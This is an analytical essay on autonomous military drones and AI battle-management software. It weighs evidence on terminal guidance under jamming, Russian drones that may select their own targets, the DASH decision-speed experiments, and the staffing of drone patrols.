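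**Replanning** means that the software calculates a new route or order of tasks from the drone's position, its remaining energy, its map and whatever the sensors have detected since launch. People set the goal, the boundaries and how much risk to accept. Working examples mostly replan the flight path. The American company Shield AI, for instance, demonstrated a drone in Ukraine with software that recognizes hazards and flies around them. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, reserve the term "full mission autonomy" for a much more demanding capability, in which a weapon receives a broad goal and develops and executes its own plan of attack. Their examples are mostly aircraft still in development, such as Boeing's Ghost Bat, which would fly as wingmen under a human pilot.

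**Coordination.** People give a group of drones its task and area. The drones then use messages from one another, or images of one another, to divide up tasks, keep apart and time their attacks. *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, a 2025 report from the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington research group, says swarming requires software for communication between drones, targeting and distributing tasks, on top of everything a single drone needs. Swarming also adds a communication link that can fail, and Wood and colleagues ask how an armed drone will behave once it loses contact with the rest of its swarm. Since 2021, Kronshtadt has advertised a large aircraft that would direct up to ten small ones, but CSIS found no sign that anyone has fielded it.

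### When the link breaks

In CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, written after President Trump's June 2026 memorandum, Bondar and Matt Mande call the radio link a "tether" and the one critical weakness that today's uncrewed systems share. Jamming, terrain or distance can cut the link, and a weapon that must still succeed then has to complete its mission without an operator.

In Ukraine, Russian troops protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that work within about 200 to 300 meters, and use larger ones to cover wide areas. Long-range drones have to cross a belt of jamming about 60 kilometers deep along the border. Ukraine's own jammers also disrupt Ukrainian drones. Hills, buildings and the curve of the Earth block radio signals too. Even a working link may deliver its picture two or three seconds late, which is too late to be useful against a fast vehicle.

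Portable jammers cut the pilot's link to the drone during the final approach. A drone flying at 100 kilometers an hour needs about 11 seconds to cover the last 300 meters, and a pilot without a picture will probably miss. With terminal guidance, the pilot locks on to the target when the drone is perhaps a kilometer away, before it enters the jammed zone, and the software flies the rest. The pilot therefore chooses the target a little over half a minute before impact.

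Bondar's CSIS study has the most useful figures on how much autonomous guidance helps. Drones engaged their targets successfully about 10 to 20 percent of the time without it and about 70 to 80 percent with it. These figures come from interviews rather than a controlled trial, though Bondar writes that people from several Ukrainian military organizations and companies agreed on them. Some of the companies interviewed sell guidance systems. The study does not give the number of missions or compare results for similar targets, pilots and levels of jamming. Success is also a fairly loose measure, because soldiers expect the drone to land within a "reasonable radius". It will probably hit the tank, but not necessarily where the armor is thin.

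The hit rates are consistent with the number of drones per target that Bondar reports. A unit whose drones hit 11 or 12 percent of the time needs eight or nine per hit on average, and at 75 percent it needs one or two. The hit rates and drone counts may be the same estimate in different forms, though. The gain also depends heavily on the pilot. Elsewhere in the study, frontline operators say that most missions with small, cheap drones succeed 10 to 15 percent of the time, but that highly skilled pilots reach 30 to 50 percent. Going from 15 to 75 percent is a fivefold improvement, while going from 40 to 75 is less than double. Bondar's summary, "three to four times", lies in between.

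Terminal guidance also compensates for clumsy steering, delayed video and swerving targets, so not all of the gain can be attributed to overcoming lost links. The improvement is probably real, because it is large and soldiers and manufacturers describe it in the same way, but the exact multiple is much less certain.

These drones were rare in 2024, when Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI features, out of nearly two million in all. Bondar estimated that the military wanted at least half of its 2025 purchases to have AI guidance. Breaking Defense (2025) said this would mean "easily a twelve-fold increase in killing power". That seems too high. If half of a fleet hits four times as often, the whole fleet hits two and a half times as often, so a twelve-fold increase would also require buying nearly five times as many drones.

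Russia has gone further in making terminal guidance standard. According to CSIS's study of Russia, every mass-produced version of the Molniya drone has at least basic terminal guidance. Russian forces reportedly launched about 2,200 Molniya-2s in September 2025, compared with roughly 400 Lancets, a loitering munition that costs many times more.

### Fiber-optic control

The main alternative is to replace the radio link with a cable. A fiber-optic drone unreels a thin glass fiber as it flies. The fiber carries video to the pilot and commands to the drone, so a radio jammer can't disrupt them. The pilot has a clear picture until impact and can break off in the last second, which is impossible with a radio-controlled drone flying through jamming on terminal guidance.

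A drone on a fiber-optic cable can't fly farther than the cable's length, and the fiber may snag or break. CSIS's study of Russia notes that long cables also add weight, reduce the payload and limit endurance. It argues that the Molniya's software gives comparable resistance to jamming without the added weight or the loss of payload and endurance, but it gives no test results for this comparison. The comparison also covers only whether the drone reaches its target, and leaves out the pilot's ability to change course or call off the attack.

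Armies can also make radio links harder to jam. In 2024, Shield AI's V-BAT reconnaissance drone passed a Ukrainian test against seven powerful jammers at once. Ukrainian forces then flew it 95 kilometers past the front line, where it found a Russian air-defense battery and sent back the coordinates for a rocket strike. Software helped the drone navigate without satellite signals, but the radio link kept working long enough for people to order the attack.

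For short-range attacks, jamming is a reason to use a cable, a better radio or terminal guidance, all of which leave the choice of target to a person. Finishing an attack on a chosen target is a different job from choosing one, so the lost-link argument doesn't support autonomous weapons in general, although it is often presented that way. Planners can choose a refinery weeks ahead, and the drone only has to find its way there. If the target is a truck near the front, the pilot can usually lock on before the jamming starts. Software has to choose the target only if it is beyond the reach of any link and nobody knew its position at launch, as with a missile launcher that moves around deep behind the front. That is a serious military problem, but it accounts for a small share of the drones that jammers bring down in Ukraine.

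### Hard cases

A drone that locks onto a vehicle its pilot picked is the easiest kind to classify. Russia's Tyuvik, a light attack drone that entered serial production in May 2025, works this way, according to its developers, cited by the Institute for the Study of War. It directs itself for a few seconds and adapts slightly to wind and the target's movements. Under the US directive, it is semi-autonomous.

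Wood and colleagues nevertheless discuss this "last mile" autonomy under the heading of autonomous weapons, because some drones have software that takes over whenever the link fails, whether or not the pilot has marked a target. If the pilot has marked one, the software finishes the attack. If not, and the software starts looking for a target, the drone becomes an autonomous weapon mid-flight. A buyer would need to know which of these the software permits.

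A group of drones ordered to attack whatever is in an area falls at the other end. A Ukrainian manufacturer has confirmed one such test, according to Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026), which summarizes a report in New Scientist. In 2024 ten quadcopters flew toward the front near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy everything they encountered, and two Russian soldiers died. This may well be the previously only rumored episode near Chasiv Yar, just west of Bakhmut. Such drones are plainly autonomous weapons, but they need very little recognition and hardly any planning to destroy everything they encounter. In that respect they were closer to a minefield than to the aircraft that Wood and colleagues have in mind.

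Drones that coordinate with each other do not necessarily choose their targets. Firstpost's *In a first, Ukraine's 3 AI drones decide when and how* (September 2025) described three Ukrainian drones that decided for themselves when and how to attack Russian forces. If people had already chosen what to attack, the software coordinated the timing and order of the three drones' attacks but did not select the targets.

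Russia's V2U is much harder to judge. It is a propeller-driven loitering munition with a warhead of about three kilograms, and Russia first used it in combat in February 2025, according to Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025). Hubina's *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* (2025) reported that Ukraine's military intelligence directorate described the drone's key feature as the "ability to autonomously search for and select targets". Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian radio expert known as "Flash" who has inspected captured V2Us, estimated in May 2025 that Russia was using 30 to 50 of them a day.

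That month, according to Beskrestnov, seven V2Us attacked the village of Velykyi Burluk. They apparently detected a cluster of vehicles near a parcel office and people at a market, formed a circle, and dived. CSIS's study of Russia treats this as a sign of autonomous target selection and even of decision-making by the group. But V2Us at the time still carried a mobile-phone modem that let an operator fly them by hand, so a person may have picked the market. Long War Journal was more careful than CSIS and said it was also possible that the programmers had told the software to treat civilian vehicles as legitimate targets.

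Better evidence comes from the wreckage of V2Us that Ukrainians recovered in October and November 2025. These drones had no modem or other means of outside communication, so nobody could have chosen or approved a target after launch. This doesn't quite prove that the drones chose their own targets, since a drone that flies to stored coordinates needs no modem either. But the V2U also has a computer powerful enough for recognition software and reportedly runs a network trained to detect objects. Autonomous selection is the most likely explanation, and CSIS concludes that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous system.

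The evidence that V2Us cooperate is weaker. Russian crews paint the drones' wings in different colors, and CSIS suggests that the drones may use these markings to recognize one another and stay in formation without radio. CSIS says that this is an inference.

### What forces have fielded

Bondar and Mande wrote in *Defining Autonomy* that "no one has fielded true end-to-end edge autonomy", where "edge" means on the drone itself. They meant a drone that takes a goal, plans its route, navigates without satellites, finds and identifies the target and chooses how to strike it. They thought Russia had come closest, with the V2U. But the paper also calls the V2U "fully autonomous", and later warns that Russia "is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine".

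The contradiction mostly disappears if "autonomous" has two meanings. Late versions of the V2U probably meet the US directive's definition of an autonomous weapon. That definition requires less than carrying out a whole mission when given a goal, and nobody has shown that the V2U plans its own missions.

An even stricter definition, under which any human configuration rules out autonomy, would exclude every weapon, so it is a poor test of how much people have delegated. In 2024 Philip Breedlove, a retired general and former NATO commander, told The Cipher Brief that there were "no truly autonomous weapons", because people configure, train and launch them and designate the area where they search for targets. But the weapons he went on to describe kill targets that they recognize by themselves, which makes them autonomous under the directive.

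Evidence since the middle of 2026 points to wider use. On 3 July the Ukrainian news item *Росія масово використовує автономні дрони "Молния" зі штучним інтелектом у Запоріжжі* (Костенко, 2026) relayed Beskrestnov's report that Russia had begun using an autonomous version of the Molniya on a large scale against the city of Zaporizhzhia. Three days later one exploded beside a gas station there and killed a 19-year-old student and two men. The New York Times investigated the strike, and Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) reported that experts believe these were the first deaths Russia had caused without a human in the loop. They may not have been the first if Beskrestnov is right about Velykyi Burluk.

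According to The Insider, operators sent the drone to a particular gas station, and its software selected an object to hit in the last stretch of the flight. The developers had reportedly trained it to recognize propane tanks, but it failed to get around a building and exploded short of them. The drone looks autonomous under the ICRC's definition, because a match with a general profile of a propane tank was supposed to trigger the strike. Its status under the US directive is debatable. The tanks at one gas station could count as a "specific group" of targets that the operators had already selected, which would make the drone semi-autonomous.

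Meduza's *NYT* (2026) points out that the account comes from Ukrainian experts, officials and investigators. Ukraine has good reason to publicize Russian recklessness, but the investigators examined the wreckage of this drone and of other Molniyas that hit the city, and wreckage is stronger evidence than observations of a drone's flight.

Kryzhanivska (2026) reports in *Ukraine Drone Brief* that Russia struck Kyiv on 2 December with drones that used autonomous guidance, and that some Russian designs can now find, select and strike targets without an operator, using small computers that cost about $100. The Ukrainian analyst Ivan Luzghin counted roughly 60 to 65 jet-powered drones over Kyiv in 48 hours of daytime attacks. Luzghin thinks Russia is using the city as a test range to calibrate optical terminal guidance and collect residents' online footage of the damage. These reports do not show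 that the drones over Kyiv chose their own targets, because drones guided to a point that planners had picked would look much the same from the ground.

As of December 2026, Russia has very probably fielded drones that pick a target within a place or area that people chose. Ukraine routinely uses recognition software and terminal guidance, and appears to have tested autonomous attack at least once. There is still no public evidence of a drone in combat that takes a broad goal and works out how to achieve it.

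### Is orchestration software a weapon?

All of these cases concern software on the drone, but the software can also be on the ground. Suppose an army has a thousand simple drones that can only fly to a point and explode. A program on the ground combines video, radar and other reports, identifies a rocket launcher, and sends the nearest drone. If no person approves the assignment, the program and the drone have together selected a target and attacked it, although neither could do both alone.

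Bondar and Mande argue that official thinking does not yet account for this arrangement, because people still apply the US directive's definition to "the effector", the munition that flies and explodes. They propose a definition that covers any agent that can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator, whether it is on board a munition or is the software that commands one. A definition limited to the munition would leave out command software that makes the decision. They also point out that Trump's memorandum requires AI systems themselves to be controllable.

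Parts of such a system already exist. Ukraine fields around 400 types of drones, and its Delta software helps track them. Volunteers started Delta in 2016 as a digital map, and it now also handles live video, the identification of friendly drones and the sharing of airspace. Russia is building an equivalent called Svod. The American Maven system is further behind in this respect, because its developers built it to show intelligence and targets, not to direct thousands of drones. For now, people use Delta to coordinate attacks they have decided on, but Bondar and Mande write that orchestration software will "eventually" carry autonomous decisions across the whole kill chain.

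One objection to their proposal is that, read strictly, it would change little. The directive may already cover the dangerous case because it refers to a weapon *system*, and a thousand drones plus the program that commands them can reasonably be described as one system. Once someone switches that system on, it selects and engages targets without an operator. If a person approves every assignment, neither definition applies, because the proposed one keeps the directive's words about further intervention.

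Bondar and Mande also give a much looser version, under which the directive would cover any agent in the military "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction". That could include Maven, and perhaps software that schedules ammunition deliveries. Wood and colleagues give good reasons to keep such software separate from weapons that fire by themselves. With software that recommends targets, the main danger is that people hand over their judgment while formally keeping the decision. With a weapon that fires by itself, they worry more about whether it is reliable and predictable. Putting both in one category would make it easier to run the wrong test, because testing how well a seeker distinguishes tanks from tractors would not show whether a tired officer reads the recommendations before approving them.

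Still, Bondar and Mande have identified a practical gap. The Pentagon buys drones and orchestration software through separate programs. A simple drone can pass as semi-autonomous because a person is supposed to pick its target, and the software can pass as a planning aid because it fires nothing. If a later update lets the software send the drones without human approval, the combination becomes an autonomous weapon that neither program submitted for senior review. The directive would need to define such a connection as a new weapon system and require officials to review it before anyone turns it on.

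## Does autonomy shorten decision time?

David Petraeus, the retired general who commanded US forces in Iraq and Afghanistan, and Isaac Flanagan argue strongly for faster decisions in their Foreign Affairs essay *The Autonomous Battlefield* (2026). They predict that drones, sensors and ground vehicles will fight in coordinated formations, and that "the side that waits for human approval before acting will lose."

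Petraeus and Flanagan want to save time mostly in the chain of command, where staff officers prepare strike options, a commander deliberates and issues orders, and subordinates pass the orders on to the people flying the drones. An autonomous formation could skip most of this because its commander would have set the area, time limit, permitted targets, prohibited actions and conditions for aborting beforehand. A commander might let the machines strike armored vehicles moving inside a defined corridor, for example, but require human confirmation for any target within 500 meters of a hospital or school. Their proposal is therefore more limited than their slogan, since the formations would wait for human approval some of the time and people would still make decisions about escalation and political purpose.

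In September 2026 General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, similarly said that advantage would go to the side that can see, understand, "decide first, and act first" (Harper, 2026, *Joint Chiefs chairman says U.S. forces must prepare to be ‘hunted’*). Bondar and Mande argue in their CSIS paper on defining autonomy that people cannot process the amount of data that large uncrewed forces will produce, or keep up with the pace of decisions.

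### The decision cycle

Caine's list closely follows a theory by John Boyd, an American fighter pilot. Boyd described combat as a repeating cycle of four steps, usually called the OODA loop: observe, orient, decide and act. In a dogfight, a pilot sees where the other aircraft is (observe), works out what it is doing and what that means (orient), picks a maneuver (decide) and flies it (act). The maneuver changes the situation, so the cycle starts again. A pilot who completes the cycle faster than the opponent forces the opponent to keep responding to positions the pilot has already left.

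In this theory, a pilot gains an advantage by completing the cycle faster than the opponent, so a two-second cycle helps against an opponent who needs four seconds but not against one who needs one. The pilot must also get the second step, orientation, right, because acting quickly on a misreading of the situation only brings the wrong move sooner. Boyd emphasized this step most.

The theory applies best to contests, such as dogfights, in which each side's moves keep changing the other's problem. It applies less well to a strike on a parked truck, where little changes unless the driver returns.

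### Where the time goes

The total time for one attack is a sum:

total = detection + transmission + recognition + authorization + weapon flight + confirmation

Decision time is the period between detecting a possible target and committing a weapon to it. It consists of transmission, recognition and authorization. Transmission carries the data to the person or system that will judge it, and carries the order back. Recognition establishes what the object is, and authorization is the decision that the weapon may attack. Decision time excludes detection, which is the time until a sensor picks up the object. It also excludes the time the weapon takes to reach the target and the time someone takes to confirm the result.

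Suppose people account for *h* seconds of a total of *T*, and software would do the same work in *m* seconds. Replacing them saves *h* − *m* seconds, which is at most *h*/*T* of the total. If the human step takes a tenth of the total, even software that decides instantly cuts the total by only a tenth. Computer engineers call this reasoning Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much faster a program runs when they speed up one part of it.

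Removing a person from the decision can save more or less time than that person's work takes. If video is sent home only so that a person can watch it, removing the person also removes the transmission time. But if a lawyer reviews the strike while the aircraft is still flying toward the area, removing the review may save no time.

### Two illustrations

The numbers in the following cases are round ones chosen to show the arithmetic.

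An attacking drone flies toward a base at 50 meters per second. The base's radar detects it 1,000 meters away, 20 seconds before it arrives. An interceptor needs 10 seconds to reach the drone, so the base has to launch within the first 10. If a person takes 12 seconds to decide, the interceptor arrives two seconds after the drone hits the base. If software decides in one second, the interceptor reaches the drone at 11 seconds, while it is still 450 meters away.

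Here, meeting the deadline matters more than the percentage of time saved. The base could have met it by cutting the human decision from 12 seconds to nine, or by using a radar that detected the drone at 1,250 meters, which would have given 25 seconds of warning. Better sensors and faster interceptors can therefore be an alternative to removing the person from the decision, although an attacker can eliminate the extra warning by flying the drone low or launching it from nearby.

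Software can decide quickly and still wait to fire. It could identify the drone in one second and give a supervisor most of the remaining nine seconds to object.

Larger attacks are harder for people. Suppose the operator has trained to make each decision in four seconds, and five drones appear at once at the same range. The operator approves the first two shots at four and eight seconds, but the third approval comes at 12 seconds, which is too late. Software that needs one second per target launches all five interceptors in time. The operator could also approve fire on the whole group with one decision, which is roughly what a captain does by switching a ship's gun to automatic.

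In a planned strike, by contrast, if preparation takes 40 minutes and the operator's final decision takes 10 seconds, removing the operator would save about 0.4 percent of the total time. Software that halved the preparation time would save 20 minutes, or 120 times as much, and the operator could still make the final decision.

In a defensive engagement, the defender must act before the incoming weapon arrives, and the consequences of waiting too long are known and terrible. The attacker in a deliberate engagement, such as the Reaper strike, chooses when to strike and spends most of the time on identification and approval. Planners can also describe a defensive target in advance fairly easily, because few things fly toward a base at 50 meters per second, although a returning friendly drone might.

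The "fleeting tactical windows" that Petraeus and Flanagan want to exploit fall between these cases. A rocket launcher may fire and drive away within five minutes. If getting permission to attack takes 15 minutes, the launcher escapes because authorization is too slow. But hardly any of that time is spent on an operator hesitating over a trigger. An autonomous formation would be faster because, as with any sensor-triggered weapon, people would have finished the reviews before launching it, without seeing that particular rocket launcher. This does shorten decision time if it is measured from detection.

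### Delays in the link

Remote control also adds delays unrelated to human judgment. *Remotely Piloted Aircraft C2 Latency during Air-to-Air Combat* (Thirtyacre, 2022) puts the one-way delay for an aircraft flown by satellite at between 0.25 and 1.0 seconds. The lower figure is close to the physical limit for satellites in geostationary orbit, because a signal moving at the speed of light takes 0.24 seconds to travel some 36,000 kilometers up and the same distance down. The delay occurs twice, first when the video is sent to the pilot and again when the pilot's command is sent to the aircraft.

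A two-second delay hardly matters in a 40-minute strike, but when a pilot is steering, it recurs with every correction. Thirtyacre, a retired Air Force colonel, measured the effect of such delays with 29 fighter pilots in a virtual-reality simulator. Each pilot flew 12 dogfights against a computer-controlled opponent, six from a fast head-on start and six from a slow side-by-side start. Within each set, Thirtyacre tested six delays, including none, in varied order and without telling the pilots which one they had.

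A pilot scored 1 for being directly behind the opponent and pointing at it, and −1 for being directly in front. In the fast fights, a delay of 1.25 seconds lowered the score by about 0.4, enough to turn an even match into a probable defeat. Pilots rolled too far or not far enough, and at delays of 0.75 seconds or more they also had trouble controlling their speed. In the slow fights, scores fell steadily as the delay increased, but in the fast ones they barely changed between 0.5 seconds and 1 second.

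Thirtyacre concludes that a slow link hurts a pilot's performance in much the same way as slow thinking, and that the two compound. The pilots had a better aircraft than their opponent and could still win at the longest delays, so the fall in scores matters more than the scores themselves. They had also all trained in cockpits, and people who fly aircraft by satellite link every day might cope better.

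This is good evidence for letting the aircraft steer itself, but it has little bearing on who should approve an attack. Takeoff and landing illustrate the difference. Crews near the front used to take off and land Predators by direct radio link because the satellite delay was "not optimal", as one pilot told U.S. Air Forces Central. The manufacturer, General Atomics, later demonstrated another solution on the MQ-9B, a newer version of the Reaper. *SATCOM Launch & Recovery Demonstrated for MQ-9B UAS* (Ball, 2019) reports that its crew commanded an automatic takeoff by satellite. People still decided that the aircraft should take off, but they no longer had to steer it with delayed controls.

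Engineers can also shorten the delay. In Defense Advancement's *MQ-9 Reaper Drone Tested with Upgraded SATCOM*, a test manager said a new satellite link would cut the Reaper's transmission time by a factor of 10. A cut that large would reduce the 1.5-second delay a Predator operator once faced to 0.15 seconds, which is possible only with satellites in much lower orbits.

### The DASH experiments

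The best public measurements of software in the decision cycle come from a series of US Air Force experiments in Las Vegas called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. Teams from several companies and one from the Air Force write software for one part of the job of a battle manager, who directs aircraft and decides which weapon to use against which target. Crews work through simulated problems without the software, and the Air Force compares their results with those of the software alone or of crews using it.

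None of this software fires weapons. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team behind the experiments, described the goal in SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’* as a move from human "in the loop" to human "on the loop". By "on the loop" he meant that the computer produces and ranks the recommendations and a person makes the final decisions, an arrangement more usually called "in the loop". DASH is therefore evidence about speeding up the preparation of an attack, not about removing the person who approves it.

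In the first experiment, in April 2025, crews worked out which objects and events called for action and what the options were. The Air Force reported that crews with software made decisions seven times as fast, handled twice as many problems and found three times as many valid solutions, according to Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment*. The software made errors about as often as people did. The American and Canadian crew worked without the software first, then did a similar scenario with it, so practice may explain part of the sevenfold gain, but probably not all of it.

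In July 2025 the task was to choose the best available weapon for a target that someone had already identified. The reported gains in speed range from 16-fold to 400-fold, partly because they count different things. In DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, Ohlund said that the machines made recommendations 16 times as fast as people and offered 30 times as many options. One of the airmen remembered needing about 10 minutes without software, while Henley, in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, an official account, reports that the machines took less than 10 seconds, which makes them at least 60 times as fast. Major General Robert Claude said that people produced three plans in about 16 minutes and the software 10 in about eight seconds. From this, Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes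 battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculated a 400-fold difference per plan. Comparing the total times instead gives a 120-fold difference.

About 70 percent of one company's recommended plans were valid. Ohlund said that correcting a single algorithm would have raised this to more than 90 percent, and considered the overall error rate comparable to that of people. Claude stressed that the errors were subtle ones, such as failing to choose the right sensor for the weather, and told Breaking Defense that a person would have to check the plans "for the foreseeable future".

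Solutions are harder to check when there are so many. Two of the companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. If 70 percent were valid, about 90 per problem would be invalid. The software ranked its suggestions, so nobody had to read them all, but a crew would then need to know how often the top few are valid, which an average over thousands of options doesn't measure.

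In the third experiment, in the fall of 2025, battle managers from the United States, Canada and Britain had to plan whole courses of action, such as an airstrike or the protection of a drifting warship. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that people took about 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their plans were "viable and tactically valid". The software took less than a minute, and 97 percent of the best tool's plans met the same standard.

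Ohlund himself gave several reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organizers had deliberately put people under stress and given them problems outside their normal training. One participant had two years' training and no experience with electronic warfare. The crews also had to use unclassified stand-ins for the networks and data they knew. People and software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, but people forgot parts of it under pressure. The gap in quality would probably have been much smaller on familiar problems.

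The company whose tool scored 97 percent had also done a lot of work in advance. Its developers had standardized the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form their software could use. The "less than a minute" does not include the time this took. In a war, someone would have to repeat some of this work whenever the guidance or the weapons data changed. The 97 percent was also the best score among several tools, so a buyer who had to choose one beforehand could expect a lower score. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part, called some of the output "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point.

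Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action is one of 13 steps toward a plan that forces can carry out. The steps surely take different amounts of time, so the Air Force would need to time the other 12 to know how much faster the whole process had become. If all 13 took equally long, finishing one instantly would save less than 8 percent of the total.

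An exercise in May 2026 came closer to that. The Air Force linked three kinds of software to identify objects, match them with weapons and draw up courses of action. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, Captain Adam Sochia said that one tasking had taken the team 50 minutes to an hour a week earlier, and that with the software they completed five or six in that time, or about 10 minutes each. This is one officer's estimate after a week of practice, and the Air Force was still analyzing the data. But the exercise covered more of the job than the earlier experiments did, so its smaller speedup is a better guide to what a real staff might gain.

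The Air Force held another DASH in July 2026. The official account, Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, contains no speed figures. In it, Ohlund said that the future of battle management "isn't just about accelerating our reaction time" and described ambiguous problems with no perfect answer.

There is much less evidence from combat. Harper notes that Pentagon leaders have praised the Maven software's contribution to the campaign against Iran, but there appear to be no public before-and-after timings for complete strikes. For now, the claim that software shortens the whole kill chain in war rests on exercises and statements by people who run or sell the systems.

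### From a fast recommendation to a sound decision

A recommendation becomes a decision when someone with authority adopts it. The decision is sound only if the plan works and someone has good reason to believe it will.

Suppose producing a plan takes *g* minutes, checking it takes *c* minutes, and a fraction *p* of plans pass. If the crew starts again after each failure, the average time to reach a sound plan is (*g* + *c*)/*p*. The third DASH experiment gives *g* and *p*, if we treat its 19 minutes as the time for a single plan. If a check takes five minutes and catches every bad plan, people need an average of (19 + 5)/0.48, or 50 minutes. With software, the average is (1 + 5)/0.97, or a little over six minutes.

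So the software is still about eight times as fast as people, although it writes plans at least 19 times as fast. If its errors are subtle enough that checking takes 15 minutes, the average time rises to 16 or 17 minutes, and the software is only three times as fast. These figures are rough, because real crews would repair a flawed plan instead of starting over. They suggest that software can speed up sound decisions a good deal, but by a much smaller factor than the one in headlines about recommendations.

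Once the software needs only a minute, people spend at least five of the six minutes checking its plans, so faster software would hardly help. To go faster, commanders would have to shorten or drop the check. Without it, they would carry out about three bad plans in every hundred with the best tool from the third experiment, and 30 with a tool that is right 70 percent of the time. How many are tolerable depends on whether a bad plan wastes fuel or kills the wrong people. A tactically valid plan can still be unlawful or foolish, so plans need checking for both even when a tool scores highly in an exercise like DASH.

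### What people do with the time

Critics of the speed argument say that the time software saves is often time someone would have spent checking. Supporters reply that software can take over routine work and leave people more time for judgment. Captain Dennis Williams, a Canadian participant in the third DASH experiment, told Henley that AI would free up time "to focus on the human aspects of warfare".

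Autonomy certainly could shorten decision time. If preparation falls from 40 minutes to 20, a commander can spend 10 of the saved minutes on a second look and still strike 10 minutes earlier. But the software doesn't require commanders to use the time this way. Sochia measured the gain in additional taskings, as one would expect from busy officers in a simulated war. A team that handles six taskings in an hour instead of one can give each at most 10 minutes, and a hurried approval may be little more than a formality.

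Waiting can also bring new information. If a drone crew watches a truck for another two minutes, a civilian may walk into view, or the people they took for soldiers may start unloading vegetables. A weapon that fires as soon as its sensor data match a profile acts only on what it has detected by then. Petraeus and Flanagan would require human confirmation near a school. That can protect a school on the map, but it helps a school bus that turns into the corridor only if the planners thought of buses and the software can recognize one.

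The best reply to this objection is that delay can also destroy information, since a crew that loses sight of the truck may have to identify it again. If the truck carries rockets, the people in it may also kill someone in the meantime. Whether to wait therefore depends on what the crew is likely to learn in the next moment and what harm the delay could do. Another hour of watching does very little harm if the target is a building that will still be there tomorrow. For the base under attack in the illustration, waiting does almost no harm until the last moment for a launch, but waiting any longer would be disastrous. Fast software is valuable there partly because it lets people use more of the available time before they commit.

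### If the opponent automates too

Boyd's advantage is relative, so an opponent can cancel it by speeding up too. If two armies each take 20 minutes to plan a strike and both buy software that does it in two minutes, neither is faster than the other, and both have less time to notice mistakes.

Petraeus and Flanagan answer that an army that insists on "human control of the tempo of battle" would then be at a serious disadvantage. Each side may do better by automating, whatever the other does, but both may still end up worse off than if neither had, especially since automated forces could escalate a fight before any commander meant them to. This gives each army a reason to want the software, but little reason to expect a lasting advantage from it. It also gives governments a reason to want limits that bind both sides.

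Defensive systems are the main exception. The drone's speed and the radar's range give the base in the illustration 20 seconds to respond, whether a person or a program launched the drone. Automating the defense therefore remains worthwhile however fast the enemy's planning becomes.

When drones hunt mobile launchers, by contrast, an opponent can cancel much of the gain without automating anything. If drones start arriving eight minutes after a launch instead of 20, a launcher crew that used to leave after 10 minutes can leave after five.

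## Does autonomy cut personnel costs?

In February 2018 Lieutenant General Steven Kwast, then head of the US Air Force's training command, told reporters it took about 10 people to operate one drone at any given time, compared with roughly 1.5 for a crewed aircraft. He called this "too expensive" and hoped that new technology, perhaps AI, would reduce the number (Pawlyk 2018, *Air Force Wants to Decrease Manning for Its UAVs*). Dahm had made much the same complaint in 2010.

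Kwast's comparison understates how many people crewed aircraft need. His figure of 1.5 seems to be the average number of people in the cockpit across one-seat and two-seat aircraft, which leaves out mechanics, planners and analysts. But he was right that an "unmanned" aircraft needs a great many people, most of whom don't fly it.

### The people behind one patrol

The Air Force counts its drone operations in combat air patrols, which it later renamed combat lines. One patrol keeps an aircraft over an area around the clock. CSIS's *Rethinking the Role of Remotely Crewed Systems in the Future Force* describes a typical Predator or Reaper patrol as having four aircraft, about 49 people in mission control and 59 at a forward base who launch, land and maintain the aircraft. The 108 people don't include the analysts who study the video.

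The Guardian's *Staffing to operate a drone patrol of a single area* (2015) includes the analysts and breaks the staff down by job. Added up across all locations, its figures are:

| Job | People |
|---|---|
| Pilots | 14 |
| Sensor operators | 14 |
| Mission coordinators | 10 |
| Maintainers | 77 |
| Video and signals analysts | 42 |
| Weapons and tactics staff | 16 |
| Leadership | 39 |
| Total | 212 |

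The graphic gives no source for these numbers, but they are close to CSIS's figures for the jobs that both cover. Official totals are a little lower. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Apples and Oranges* puts a Predator or Reaper patrol at about 170 people, and the U.S. Air Force's *Piecing the puzzle together, RPAs provide crucial combat air patrol capabilities* puts it at nearly 200. These people come from more than 30 career fields and include weather forecasters, according to an article on Air Force Reserve Command's website.

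Ten of the 14 pilots work in mission control, where they take turns in what is usually a single seat. They split the week's 168 hours, so each flies for about 17 and spends the rest of their working time on briefings, training, other duties and leave. Unlike a fighter, which has to land before its pilot is exhausted, a drone can stay up while a fresh crew takes over. That is why it "demands more manning than a manned aircraft per sortie", as Lieutenant Colonel Rob Perrin, a reservist about to train on the Predator, told Air & Space Forces Magazine.

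But drone sorties are also much longer. Reapers flew up to nearly 1,500 hours a year each, while crewed reconnaissance aircraft typically flew between 400 and 800. CSIS found that the personnel cost of one Reaper was similar to that of one F-22 fighter, but that drones cost considerably less than crewed aircraft per flight hour. The comparison leaves out the analysts, reasonably, because the same video from a crewed aircraft would need just as many. So drones already save labor per hour of surveillance, and they need so many people partly because commanders want so many hours of it.

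The table also shows that pilots and sensor operators make up only 28 of the 212 people, or 13 percent. Even if software flew the aircraft and aimed its cameras perfectly, the other 184 jobs would remain. A larger saving would have to come from maintenance, analysis or management. The time saved by automating one step of a strike is limited in the same way.

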